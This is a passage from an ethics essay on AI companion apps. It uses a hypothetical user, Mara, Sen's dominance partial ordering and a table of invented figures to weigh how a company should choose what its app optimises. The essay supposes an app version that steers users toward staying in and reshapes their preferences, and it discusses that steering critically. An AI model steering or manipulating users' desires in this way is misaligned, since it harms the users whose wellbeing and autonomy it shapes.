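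The company has more reason to take this care than a shopkeeper would. Sen remarks in a footnote that we are responsible for our own desires but have no such direct responsibility for other people's. That is true of a shopkeeper whose customer arrives already wanting cigarettes, but much less true of a company that helped produce the desire it is serving.

This reply doesn't cover every request. Sometimes Mara wants warmth, and any way of giving it to her changes that desire. The company then has to decide whether comforting her tonight is worth making her want it more tomorrow. After a frightening night at the hospital it clearly is, and the company can admit that it is influencing her. The objection shows that helping isn't neutral, but the case for helping doesn't depend on neutrality.

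### Choosing what to optimise instead

Instead of training the app on Mara's approval, the company could ask paid raters to judge conversations against a standard for good companions, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest for assistants. But *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that such data is fixed when developers collect it, while users keep changing. By leaving out long-term users, the company would also miss things that only they know. OpenAI, for example, says it learned from the people who wanted GPT-4o back.

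The company could also measure several things that matter to people's lives without adding them up. Under a rule Sen calls the dominance partial ordering, one life ranks above another if it has more of at least one valuable thing and no less of any other. The example below applies this rule to invented monthly averages for users of three versions of the app.

| Version | Evenings with other people | Nights of good sleep | Enjoyment out of 10 |
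|---|---|---|---|
| Steers users towards staying in | 4 | 18 | 5 |
| Doesn't steer | 7 | 20 | 6 |
| Doesn't steer and closes at ten | 7 | 22 | 5 |

The rule ranks both versions that don't steer above the one that does, so the company can reject steering without deciding how much sleep is worth compared with enjoyment. It doesn't rank those two against each other, since users of one sleep better and users of the other enjoy themselves more. The company could offer both and let Mara choose.

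Now suppose users of the steering version come to love their evenings in and rate them 8. This could easily happen, since many people in the month-long trial came to like the AI more. The steering version is now best on enjoyment and worst on everything else, so the rule can't rank it below the others. To reject it, the company would have to say how much enjoyment makes up for three fewer evenings with other people. It could drop enjoyment from the list because the app has influenced it, but Sen thinks happiness clearly matters to how well someone is living, though other things matter too.

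The ideal of a good assistant doesn't settle this either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let a person's values change through exploration, reflection or even drift, as long as the assistant doesn't manipulate them, but they acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. Mara's growing love of quiet evenings could come from drift or manipulation, and the company would need to know which before it could say whether a good companion would have allowed the change.

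This is the only one of the three objections that remains. Separating the four questions lets the company answer Mara tonight without judging her desire, but to build next year's version, the company needs some view of what a good companion does for people like her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate such standards. For a companion app, that would include current users like Mara, their relatives, and people who have stopped using the app. This group would be less biased than the company alone, but it would still have to decide how much an evening with friends should count for someone who no longer wants one.
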